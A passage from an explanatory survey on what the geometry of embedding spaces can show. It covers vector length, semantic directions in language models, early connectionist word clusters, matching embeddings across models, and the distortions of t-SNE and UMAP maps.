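Oyama and colleagues measured this error by shuffling the text. When words are in random order, knowing one doesn't help predict its neighbours, so every KL divergence should be zero, but for rare words it was still very large. To correct for this, they averaged each word's KL divergence over ten shuffled texts and subtracted that average from its value in the original text. Retraining the vectors on shuffled text would have taken too long, so they corrected each word's squared length by subtracting a value near the low end of the range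 for words of similar frequency.

The correction made both measures more useful. Proper nouns tend to appear in narrower contexts than verbs, so they should have longer vectors. A randomly chosen proper noun had a longer vector than a randomly chosen verb about 66% of the time before the correction and 84% afterward.

A harder task was to pick the more general word in a pair such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat. The general word should have the shorter vector. Since general words are usually more common, Oyama and colleagues separated the pairs in which the general word was more frequent from those in which it was rarer, then averaged the accuracy for the two groups, so that always choosing the more frequent word would score 50%. Squared length scored 59% before the correction and 69% after it. For pairs in which the general word was rarer, accuracy rose from 25% to 62%. Length therefore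 carries some information about generality beyond frequency, but not enough to identify the more general word in a given pair with confidence.

The theory extends to language models whose last layer turns dot products into probabilities for the next word. Each vector then represents a word in its context, and the KL divergence compares the model's prediction at that point with its average prediction. Oyama and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though it was less clear than in skip-gram.

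### Directions as scales

In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Ratings on dozens of scales depended mostly on three factors, which the psychologists named evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for these scales in the table of word vectors at the start of a language model, mainly in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They built the direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. For kind–cruel, they subtracted the vector for "cruel" from the vector for "kind", rescaled the difference to length 1, and averaged it with the differences for nine similar pairs. A word's place on the scale is its cosine similarity with this direction, which ignores length and depends only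 on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

They did this for 28 scales and 301 words, and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlation was between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. This is a successful prediction test, since nobody used the ratings to choose the directions. But a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.7 explains about half, which means many words must be noticeably out of place.

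Three principal components captured 40 to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The strongest component was good–bad, as in the human survey, and the third roughly matched activity. The survey's second component ran from words such as "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", which suggests potency, but Gemma's ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", and Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy.

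The three components summarize only the 28 scales. The researchers chose scales on which people rate words, so a word's grammar, spelling or subject could depend on many other directions in the embedding that the analysis never examined.

The directions also overlap. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the more closely two scales were related in people's ratings, the more similar their directions tended to be, with a correlation of 0.76. The overlap could be a flaw caused by fitting many features into too few dimensions, or it could reflect how people use the words. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues reduced the overlap with a transformation that gives the word vectors the same spread in every direction. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, so at least some of the overlap seems to reflect how people use the words. This transformation differs from the one Oyama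 and colleagues used, which is based on the context vectors.

To test whether the model uses these positions, they moved a word's vector along one scale by 35% of the vector's length, restored its original length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine similarity between their directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points. The larger Gemma models showed smaller but still substantial effects.

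Position along these directions therefore affects the model's answers, but no direction stands for kindness alone. A word's position on the kind–cruel scale partly reflects how beautiful, soft or good the word is.

### Axes and clusters of words

Researchers built these scales as directions from pairs of words. The axes of the space, which are the individual numbers in each vector, are much harder to interpret. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) studied 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. They collected more than 6,500 words in 110 categories, such as metals, cooking and geography, and checked whether the words at either end of each axis belonged to the same category. The GloVe axes scored little better than random numbers.

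There were exceptions, such as an axis that mostly separated the sciences from other words. Another axis mixed housing, rooms and sciences, and a third was weakly related to many categories. The rotation argument would lead us to expect this, since rotating the word vectors and context vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. A direction from "cruel" to "kind" rotates with the words, while the axes stay fixed.

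Şenel and colleagues also measured how strongly each category stood out on each axis by comparing the average and spread of its words with those of all other words. Words about cars, for example, averaged −0.08 on one axis, close to the overall average of −0.04, but their standard deviation was 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the whole vocabulary. If both distributions are Gaussian, learning that a word is about cars gives 0.64 bits of information about its position on that axis, almost entirely because the car words have a narrower spread.

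Here, a small region carries information relative to the distribution of the actual vocabulary rather than a uniform spread. Stretching the axis would not change the result, as with the density ratios on the digit map.

Summed over all axes, metals stood out most and words related to pirates least. Şenel and colleagues attribute this to the metals being few and tightly clustered and the pirate words being widely scattered. This doesn't make "metal" a more meaningful category than "pirate". Metal names can replace one another in many sentences, whereas the words we associate with pirates belong to the same kind of story and may otherwise have little in common.

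Some categories may not form clusters. Şenel and colleagues point out that people can group a snail, a tractor and a tortoise because all three are slow. The vectors for these words are probably far apart, since we write about tractors and tortoises in different contexts. A fast–slow direction might still place all three near the slow end.

### Between the words

A language model has a limited number of word vectors, so nearly all of the space around them is empty. In *Mapping the semantic void*, a LessWrong post, mwatkins (2023) tested whether that empty space means anything by inserting arbitrary points into GPT-J in place of a word and asking the model for a typical definition. GPT-J has vectors for 50,257 tokens (words and word fragments) in 4,096 dimensions, and most of them lie at a distance of about 1 from the average vector.

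At the average itself, GPT-J gave the definition "a person who is not a member of a group". Random points further out gave definitions that depended on their distance:

| Distance from the average | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| up to about 1 | members of groups, power, states of being |
| about 2 to 200 | also small round things, holes, royal families, animals and plants |
| beyond about 500 | almost only members of groups |

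Definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the zone containing the tokens. The post tentatively described the layers as a primitive ontology, a basic way of dividing up what exists.

GPT-J gave more sensible definitions for points in line with real words. *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), by the same author, followed a line from the average through "broccoli". GPT-J defined points on it as a vegetable from about half of broccoli's distance from the average to roughly 145 times that distance. On a line from "radio" to "laundry", the definitions were about broadcasting up to the midpoint. GPT-J defined the next point as a place to buy or sell things, and the one after that as a place where clothes are washed. The definitions changed abruptly like this between most pairs of words, though GPT-J defined a point between "Laos" and "trumpet" as a trumpet-like instrument from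 the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

Commenters on the original post objected that the layers could come from how GPT-J processes its input. Before each main step, the model applies layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, so the vector's direction from the origin matters more than its distance from the average of the tokens.

Some geometry makes this objection more concrete. The average lies 1.72 from the origin, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to it. A point 0.5 from the average therefore differs from it in direction by only 16 degrees, and a point at a distance of 1 differs by 30 degrees. At a distance of 10 the angle is already 80 degrees, and it can grow only about 10 degrees more. Distance from the average is therefore partly a measure of angle. This fits the broccoli line, where the direction changes little once the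 point is far out. The geometry doesn't explain why definitions become less varied between 10 and 500, though very long vectors may outweigh whatever the later layers add.

The author replied that layer normalization can't be central, because similar definitions appear without any inserted point. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), a follow-up covering sixteen models, reports that several also gave definitions about members and non-members of groups when asked to define an empty pair of quotation marks. GPT-4's base version gave "a person who is not a member of the clergy".

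This reply is evidence against normalization as the source of the wording, but it also weakens the case for an ontology in the space. If a model gives the same definition when there is no word at all, that definition is probably its default output for a dictionary entry. When the author changed the prompt to begin "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions near the average became "to be" or "to become". Normalization may still help determine which points produce the default. Training only ever used the 50,257 rows of the table, so nothing in it pushed the points between them to have a meaning.

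### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Because cosine similarity ignores length, people often use it to measure how similar two words, documents or products are in meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in some trained models. Their example is a recommender system that gives every user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

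Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1, and the films have a cosine similarity of 0. If we divide the second number of every film by 10 and multiply the second number of every user by 10, the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user becomes (2, 10). The scores are still 3 and 1, but the cosine similarity of the films is now 0.98. If we rescale the first number instead, the cosine similarity is −0.98. The same predictions can come from vectors that make the films seem nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite.

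Whether training removes this freedom to rescale depends on how it penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, as in one common method, every rescaling is equally good. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues found a solution in which every item had a cosine similarity of zero to every other item. If the penalty applies separately to the user and item vectors, the solution is unique except for rotations, which leave cosines unchanged. Steck and colleagues caution that the unique solution isn't necessarily the best measure of meaning.

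They suggest training the model on cosine similarity from the start, or comparing the model's predictions instead of its vectors. In the example, the second option would mean comparing two films by their predicted scores from all users, which no rescaling can change.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from how people train the vectors, not from cosine similarity. Requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training rules out most rescalings, because they would change some of the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed the angles. Many newer systems that match images or sentences, such as CLIP, normalize their vectors during training.

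Bouhsine's proof leaves out some special cases. If we shrink the two films to length 1, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first number of each by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With many items pointing in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps them all at length 1, so the remedy should work in practice.

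The same freedom exists inside other networks. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, changed the coordinates of its codes, and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two codes changed by 0.13 on average. Each code kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours (an average Jaccard index of 0.72). With CIFAR-10, the cosines changed by only 0.05, but the neighbour overlap was again 0.72.

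Cain chose the change of coordinates, so the experiment shows what could vary without affecting the network, but not how much it varies between training runs. The cosines that Kozlowski and colleagues measured, for example, agree with human ratings too well to be arbitrary. But that agreement is evidence from outside the model, and without such evidence we can infer little about meaning from a high cosine similarity.

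### Comparing distances with an expert's categories

A stricter check of this kind compares the whole pattern of distances with one that experts drew up separately. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, used posts from 28 Reddit communities. Seventeen were about mental health topics, such as anxiety, ADHD and depression, and eleven were about other subjects, such as jokes and personal finance. The researchers embedded the posts with two sizes of the Qwen3-Embedding model, averaged the vectors for each community, and computed the cosine distance between every pair of averages.

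For comparison, two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology, marked which of 14 symptoms were typical of each community. The distance between two communities is the share of their combined symptoms that they don't have in common. Anxiety has five of the symptoms and ADHD has four of those five, so their distance is 0.2. Anxiety and autism have no symptoms in common, so their distance is 1.

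Zhu and colleagues then checked whether the two sets of distances ranked the pairs similarly. Across all 28 communities, the rank correlation was 0.70 for the smaller model and 0.74 for the larger one. These figures are inflated because 11 of the communities have no symptoms by definition, and a model could score well just by separating them from the rest. Among the 17 mental-health communities alone, the correlations were 0.541 and 0.628.

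They also trained both models to recognize which community a post came from, and the correlations for the 17 communities rose to 0.712 and 0.763. The training labels contained no information about symptoms or about which communities were alike, so the improvement suggests that learning to tell the communities apart also arranged related ones in a way that makes more clinical sense.

People with similar symptoms may also write in a similar tone or about similar subjects. Controlling for emotional tone hardly changed the results, but controlling for post topics reduced the correlation across all 28 communities from 0.70 to 0.42 for the smaller model before the extra training, and from 0.74 to 0.45 for the larger one. Topic therefore explains a good part of the match, but it may not be purely a source of error. People with insomnia write about sleep, so removing that topic also removes a symptom.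 Zhu and colleagues ran this control on all 28 communities, so it doesn't show how much of the finer match among the 17 depends on topic.

The expert list is also coarse. It gives addiction and alcoholism identical symptoms, and it describes online communities rather than people with a diagnosis. A good match means that the distances between communities resemble the overlap between their symptoms, not that we can infer a person's symptoms from the position of a single post.

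## Word clusters in early neural networks: whose categories are they?

Zhu and colleagues compared a model's distances with experts' categories. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers had already noticed that small networks grouped sounds and words in ways linguists would recognize, even though the training data didn't label those groups. This started a dispute over whether the categories belonged to the networks, their training text or the people interpreting the results.

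### Vowels, nouns and "zog"

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, described NETtalk, a network that learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds. Its latent codes were the activities of a layer of hidden units between input and output. To see which codes were alike, they used hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest codes first, then the closest groups, until one tree contains them all. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) recount in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that NETtalk's tree had the hard "c" next to "k", and that its highest branches separated vowels from consonants.

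*Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* later found a finer pattern among the vowels. Their codes reflected vowel height and place of articulation, which describe how the mouth forms a vowel, although the training data didn't describe sounds in those terms. NETtalk's mistakes followed the same pattern, which suggests that its output depended on these positions. But the paper also found that simple correspondences between vowels and their spellings already contain most of this information, so NETtalk could have learned the pattern from English spelling.

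Elman (1990) found similar groups among words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", by filling templates with random words from categories such as humans, food and verbs of destruction. The vocabulary had 29 words, and the text was 27,354 words long, with no breaks between sentences. Each word switched on a different input unit, so the inputs for "cat" and "mouse" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash".

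Elman trained the network to predict the next word. It had 150 hidden units and another 150 units that stored a copy of the hidden units' previous activity, so earlier words could influence the prediction. After six passes through the text, its predictions were close to the true frequencies of the possible next words (an average cosine of 0.916). Elman then averaged the hidden units' activity for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree separated nouns from verbs, animate from inanimate nouns, humans from animals, and food from breakable things. It also grouped the verbs by whether they took an object.

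Averaging can produce such groups even without any learning, as Elman acknowledges in a footnote crediting Tony Plate. A hidden code depends partly on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their average codes will be similar. Elman therefore also clustered every occurrence separately. This produced the same tree, with every occurrence on its own word's branch. Running the analysis on an untrained network would have been a more direct check, because the preceding words affect individual codes too.

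In another experiment, Elman ran the network, without further training, on new sentences in which "man" was replaced with "zog", a word the network had never received. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. This is a successful prediction, but the network had learned nothing about "zog", so its position must have come mainly from the words before it. Elman says the hidden codes aren't word representations in the conventional sense, because they also reflect the context.

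Elman also says that the network has no access to the content of its categories, since nothing connects them to the real world. Jay McClelland compared the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

### The same groups from counting words

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argues that trees like Elman's mainly reflect the text a network was trained on. The argument builds on work by Finch and Chater, who counted which words appeared within two places of each common word in a large collection of messages from online discussion groups, then clustered the words with similar counts. The groups corresponded closely to grammatical and semantic categories, and some were better than Elman's, although no neural network was involved.

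Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a similar network on Elman's task, using sentences from the same simple grammar. They also calculated the probability of each next word directly from the text. Clustering these probabilities gave much the same tree as clustering the network's codes.

Their own network's tree was less tidy than Elman's and separated nouns from verbs poorly. It improved greatly when they averaged the hidden codes by the next word instead of the current one. The same network can therefore yield good or poor categories, depending on how a researcher groups its codes.

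Counting was enough because Elman's program chose at random between words of the same category, so "plate" and "glass" appeared in the same positions about equally often. Elman withheld the category labels from the network but used the categories to write every sentence. The network recovered Elman's categories from the text.

Thornton's objection undermines the idea that a neat tree reveals something special about neural networks, but it doesn't show that the network fails to use the groups. The output layer receives only the hidden code, so if two words lead to different predictions, their codes must differ. But if two words lead to the same predictions, their codes don't have to be close together. To find out whether the predictions depend on the clusters, we would need to apply the use test by moving codes from one cluster to another.

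The objection doesn't make the categories arbitrary either. Thornton suggests that natural categories probably come from statistical regularities, unlike the class of blue things that have been near someone singing "Amazing Grace". This is close to Yudkowsky's view of when a category deserves a name. Thornton also notes that Finch and Chater had studied only language, and that their results applied directly to only one type of network.

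### Can positions in two networks have the same content?

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a network's space of possible activity patterns captures meaning, and that similar concepts have nearby positions in that space. According to Laakso and Cottrell, this view explains why people largely agree about which things are similar and why they recognize a word faster after seeing a related one.

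Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the view gives no way to compare two minds. If a concept's content is its position in a space, two people can share the concept only if they have the same space, which seems to require the same dimensions with the same meanings. But deciding whether two dimensions have the same meaning is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that the view leads to holism, the idea that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the person's other thoughts. What I mean by "dog" would then depend on what I mean by "lightbulb". They thought this would make communication and language learning impossible.

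Laakso and Cottrell accept that content depends on relations within a space, but reply that we can compare those relations without interpreting the dimensions. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the hidden codes.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of codes.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose one network has two hidden units and gives red, yellow and blue the codes (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between the colours are 3, 4 and 5. Another network has three hidden units and gives the same colours the codes (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9). Its distances are 6, 8 and 10, each twice the corresponding distance in the first network, so the correlation between the two sets is 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space would not change the correlation,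 though uneven stretching could.

They tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a list of light intensities at different wavelengths, which they encoded in three ways. In a fourth version, the input was only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. They compared these versions to species with different senses.

Correlations between networks with the same type of input were above 0.87, despite different random starting weights. Correlations between the three versions based on light were above 0.8, but the distances between the inputs were already correlated at about 0.6 or more. Correlations with the networks that received only list numbers were somewhat lower.

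In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same type of input had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other. The distances between their codes were only weakly correlated with the distances between the inputs (0.23 for light and 0.33 for list numbers). But the correlation between networks trained on light and networks trained on list numbers was only about 0.3, and Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low figure to shorter training.

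These results answer Fodor and Lepore's claim that we could never tell whether two spaces have similar relations, but they don't show that similar relations amount to the same content. If two networks trained on the same random labels collapsed completely, each would have one point per class, with equal distances between the points. The correlation would be 1, although the inputs in each class have nothing in common except their label. A high correlation can therefore simply mean that both networks learned to divide up the inputs in the same way.

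The measure also does not show that two networks work in the same way. Neuroscientists compare brains and models with a closely related method, representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that this method can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms. For example, if all the bananas in a set of pictures are yellow and all the apples are red, a system that detects shape and one that detects colour could produce similar distances between the pictures.

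Fodor and Lepore also raised what they called the problem of collateral information. People with different histories, such as a vet and a postal worker, may know very different things about dogs. If those differences change the position of "dog", a theory of content has to explain how the two can still mean the same thing by the word. Calvo Garzón argues in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003) that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't help Churchland's supporters answer this. The simulations seem a poor test of the problem, because all the networks in each experiment learned the same five categories from the same set of colour samples.

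### Clusters as the carriers of content

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, develops Churchland's approach but proposes that clusters of codes, rather than single points, carry content. Slightly different codes for two pictures of cats could then represent the same thing. The theory also explains how a network can acquire an entirely new representation, because training can create a cluster where there was none.

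On this account, a cluster's content depends on the inputs that produce it, the outputs it leads to and the circumstances in which it developed. For example, a network might learn to open a door for cats. Cat pictures produce one of its clusters, the cluster causes the door to open, and it formed because training rewarded opening the door for cats. This history gives us a reason, which a correlation between codes and animals would not, to call it a mistake when a picture of a fox lands in the cluster.

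If history helps determine content, an exact copy of the network that came about by chance might have no content, even though it would behave the same way. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Shea replies that we could drop the historical requirement, but we would then have less reason to attribute content to the network. Shea also requires that we can identify the carriers of content from the system's internal states, and that they correspond to causal processes inside it, so a cluster that has no effect on the output would not qualify.

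This account suggests that the "food" cluster in Elman's network represents something like "words that can follow 'eat'", rather than things that people can eat, because the network received and predicted words.

### When two learners' labels match

Two people also need matching categories to understand each other, even though their brains differ. John Wentworth and David Lorell try to state when this is possible in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They imagine two learners who each sort the same kind of data into clusters, and give three conditions under which the cluster labels match:

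- Predictive agreement: both learners expect the same distribution of new data.
- Mediation: once we know an item's cluster, its features tell us nothing more about each other.
- Redundancy: we can still identify the cluster with confidence if we ignore any one feature.

For example, we can recognize a cat without seeing its tail, so "cat" meets the redundancy condition for that feature. It meets the mediation condition less well, because a cat with long fur on its back probably has long fur on its tail too. The "wiggins" from Yudkowsky's essay fail the redundancy condition, since we can't identify a green-eyed, black-haired person without seeing both features.

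Wentworth and Lorell call a label that meets the last two conditions a natural latent. Roughly, the two learners' labels match because each contains the information in the other. The first learner's label captures everything the features share (mediation), and the second learner's label depends only on information the features share (redundancy), so the first label must contain the information in the second. The same argument works in reverse.

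They tested this on about 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as two learners. Mediation held exactly, but only because this kind of model assumes that features are independent within each cluster. To test redundancy, they ignored each feature in turn and measured how many bits of information about the label were lost.

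| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label | 1.570 bits | 1.571 bits |
| Total lost by ignoring each feature in turn | 0.168 bits | 0.246 bits |
| Uncertainty about the label given all four features | 0.099 bits | 0.099 bits |
| Predicted maximum uncertainty given the other run's label | 0.366 bits | 0.444 bits |
| Measured uncertainty given the other run's label | 0.222 bits | 0.222 bits |

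The predicted maximum is the run's own redundancy loss plus the remaining uncertainty for both runs. For the first run, this is 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits. The measured uncertainty was well below this maximum. Knowing one run's label removed about 1.35 of the 1.57 bits (86%) of uncertainty about the other's.

The predicted maximum isn't strictly guaranteed here because the two runs made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to account for such differences. Both runs also used the same algorithm on the same data, so this is an easy case.

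Unlike a comparison of distances, the argument still works if we stretch or otherwise re-encode any single feature. However, both learners must divide the data into the same features. If one of them used mixtures of the four measurements, the conditions might no longer hold. Fodor and Lepore's question about shared dimensions therefore becomes a question about shared features. Wentworth and Lorell hope to answer it by assuming that all learners agree on which things are near each other in space and time.

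Their proposal could also help explain how children learn a word from a few examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no categories of million-bit images, far too many to choose between by trial and error. If a child has already found the clusters, one example may be enough to show which cluster a word refers to.

### Translating one model's embeddings into another's

Laakso and Cottrell needed to know which codes came from the same input, but newer methods can match two embedding spaces without this information. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator, vec2vec, between models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. They used a million vectors from one model and a million from another, with no passage in common. The translated vectors had to be indistinguishable from the second model's real ones, preserve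 the dot products between passages, and return to their starting points when translated back.

To test the translator, they gave it the first model's vector for a new passage and checked whether the result was closer to the second model's vector for that passage than to its vectors for 8,191 others. The result was closer to the correct vector 82 to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because both models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors were nearly compatible before translation. For models with different origins, the untranslated vectors almost never matched.

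The translated vectors also preserved content. Jha and colleagues used them to reconstruct emails from the energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email.

The method was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy for models with different origins ranged from 1 to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, it ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable. Only 3 of 15 attempts with one pair of unrelated models reached 80% accuracy.

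The instability seems to come from the training method, because Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, obtained more consistent results with a simpler one:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters, and calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of cluster centres.
2. Match the clusters of the two models so that their tables of similarities agree as closely as possible.
3. Describe each passage by its similarity to the matched centres, and use these descriptions to pair it with similar passages from the other model.
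4. Find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the pairs, then repeatedly improve the pairing and the alignment.

Dar repeated the first two steps 30 times and combined the results to reduce errors. Accuracy was 96 to 100% for every pair of text models. The method needed only 60,000 passages and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

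This is a stronger reply to Fodor and Lepore than the colour experiments, because the relations between clusters were enough to match one model's clusters to the other's. A rotation also preserves distances and angles, so these models must arrange passages in much the same way.

A steering vector is a direction added to a language model's codes to change its output. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* reports that steering vectors can carry over to another model of the same family, even if the two models have different numbers of dimensions.

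Thornton's objection applies here too. All these models learned from large amounts of human text, so the structure they share may come from the text. That structure may also include features such as style or length that have little to do with meaning. Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, would be better evidence that the structure reflects the world.

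Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined the evidence for this and found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores, even if their representations aren't really more alike. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after randomly shuffling the data.

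After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models trained on different kinds of data still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in whether they apply to small or large parts of the space. If the contrast holds up, an image model and a language model could both place spaniels next to terriers, but at different distances.

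## Two-dimensional maps of cells: what t-SNE and UMAP pictures can show

Researchers often draw an embedding with hundreds of dimensions as a flat picture, usually with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but they don't keep distances in proportion. Biologists use the pictures to look for types of cell, and AI researchers use them to look at latent codes.

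### From distances to neighbours

t-SNE gives each point a dot in the plane, as follows:

1. For each point, give every other point a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them in the original space and σ is a width. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours.
2. Choose σ separately for each point, so that every point's probabilities have the same entropy. The user sets this through the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy and works roughly as a number of neighbours. A perplexity of 30 means 4.91 bits, the entropy of 30 equally likely neighbours.
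3. Place the dots in the plane and calculate neighbour probabilities for them too, this time with a weight of 1/(1 + d²).
4. Move the dots little by little to reduce the KL divergence of the data's probabilities from the plane's.

This loss mainly penalizes separating neighbours. A pair with a probability of 0.1 in the data and 0.01 in the plane adds 0.33 bits to the divergence, while a pair with those values swapped subtracts 0.03 bits. Points that are not neighbours still move apart, because the plane's probabilities must add up to 1 and any probability given to distant pairs leaves less for neighbouring ones.

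UMAP works similarly. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (2022) describes how UMAP links each point to its k nearest neighbours, weights the links, and arranges the dots to minimize the cross-entropy between the links in the data and those in the plane. A link of length d has a weight of exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where ρ is the distance to the point's nearest neighbour and σ again adapts to each point. UMAP treats all unlinked pairs of points the same, however far apart they are in the data.

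### Why areas and gaps can mislead

Suppose a point has three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1. Their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. In a group that is ten times as spread out, the distances are 10, 20 and 30. Step 2 sets σ to 10, and the probabilities are again 81%, 18% and 1%. If the two groups are far apart, t-SNE has the same target probabilities for both, so drawing one larger than the other does not lower the loss. The dense group therefore ends up about as crowded on the page as the sparse one. The same happens in UMAP, because ρ and σ grow with the distances.

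The area of an island therefore depends mostly on how many points it contains. We had to choose new coordinates to even out the density on the invented digit map, but t-SNE and UMAP do much of this automatically. A small island of cells usually means that the sample contains few cells of that kind, perhaps because the experimenter collected few. We could calculate the island's surprisal against a uniform page, but we would learn little about how alike the cells are and nothing about what they have in common.

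The gaps between groups are no more reliable. If every point in an isolated group has all its nearest neighbours inside the group, moving the whole group ten times farther away in the original data doesn't change UMAP's links, weights or loss. In t-SNE, the weight of a point ten widths away is already about 2 × 10⁻²², so moving it farther changes almost nothing.

t-SNE also tends to widen gaps. The weight in the data falls much faster with distance than the weight in the plane, so dots have to move far apart to reach an equally low weight. The table ignores the division by the sum of the weights.

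| Distance in the data, in widths | Weight | Distance in the plane with the same weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.00034 | 55 |

Doubling the distance in the data from two widths to four multiplies the distance in the plane by about 22. Real maps stretch distances less than this because pairs with tiny probabilities hardly affect the loss.

Groups can look equally distinct in these maps whether the data separate them well or poorly. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 10 apart. If we give every point an extra axis of its own and move it 22.4 units along that axis, every squared distance grows by 1,000. Distances are then 31.6 within a group and 33.2 between groups, a difference of only 5%. All of a point's weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels when we divide them by their sum, so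 t-SNE's target is unchanged. UMAP's target is also unchanged if we add a constant to every distance, because its formula subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour.

### Islands of cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in each cell, so each cell is described by a long list of numbers. Biologists commonly reduce this list to a few dozen numbers with PCA, then to two with t-SNE or UMAP. They often interpret the separate groups of points in the resulting picture as cell types. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (2019), a tutorial, warned that t-SNE may exaggerate differences between cell populations and that the number of clusters can change with t-SNE's perplexity setting. It still recommended UMAP for exploring data.

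Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much these pictures distort the gene data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest neighbours in the picture. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists was above 0.7, and a distance of 0.7 means that a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The PCA step, which comes before t-SNE or UMAP, also lost many neighbours on its own. Chari and Pachter then ranked the cell types by how close they were to one another. The rankings in the picture had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the gene data.

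Data from mouse embryos contained more than two million small groups of cells in which every cell was about equally far from every other. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way. In the UMAP picture, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group grew by a factor of between 4 and 200. Some distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points in a plane can all be equally far from each other.

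Other experiments produced structure that wasn't in the data:

- They rolled a flat sheet into a spiral in three dimensions. A perfect map would unroll it, but UMAP never recovered the sheet, and with some settings it broke the sheet into islands.
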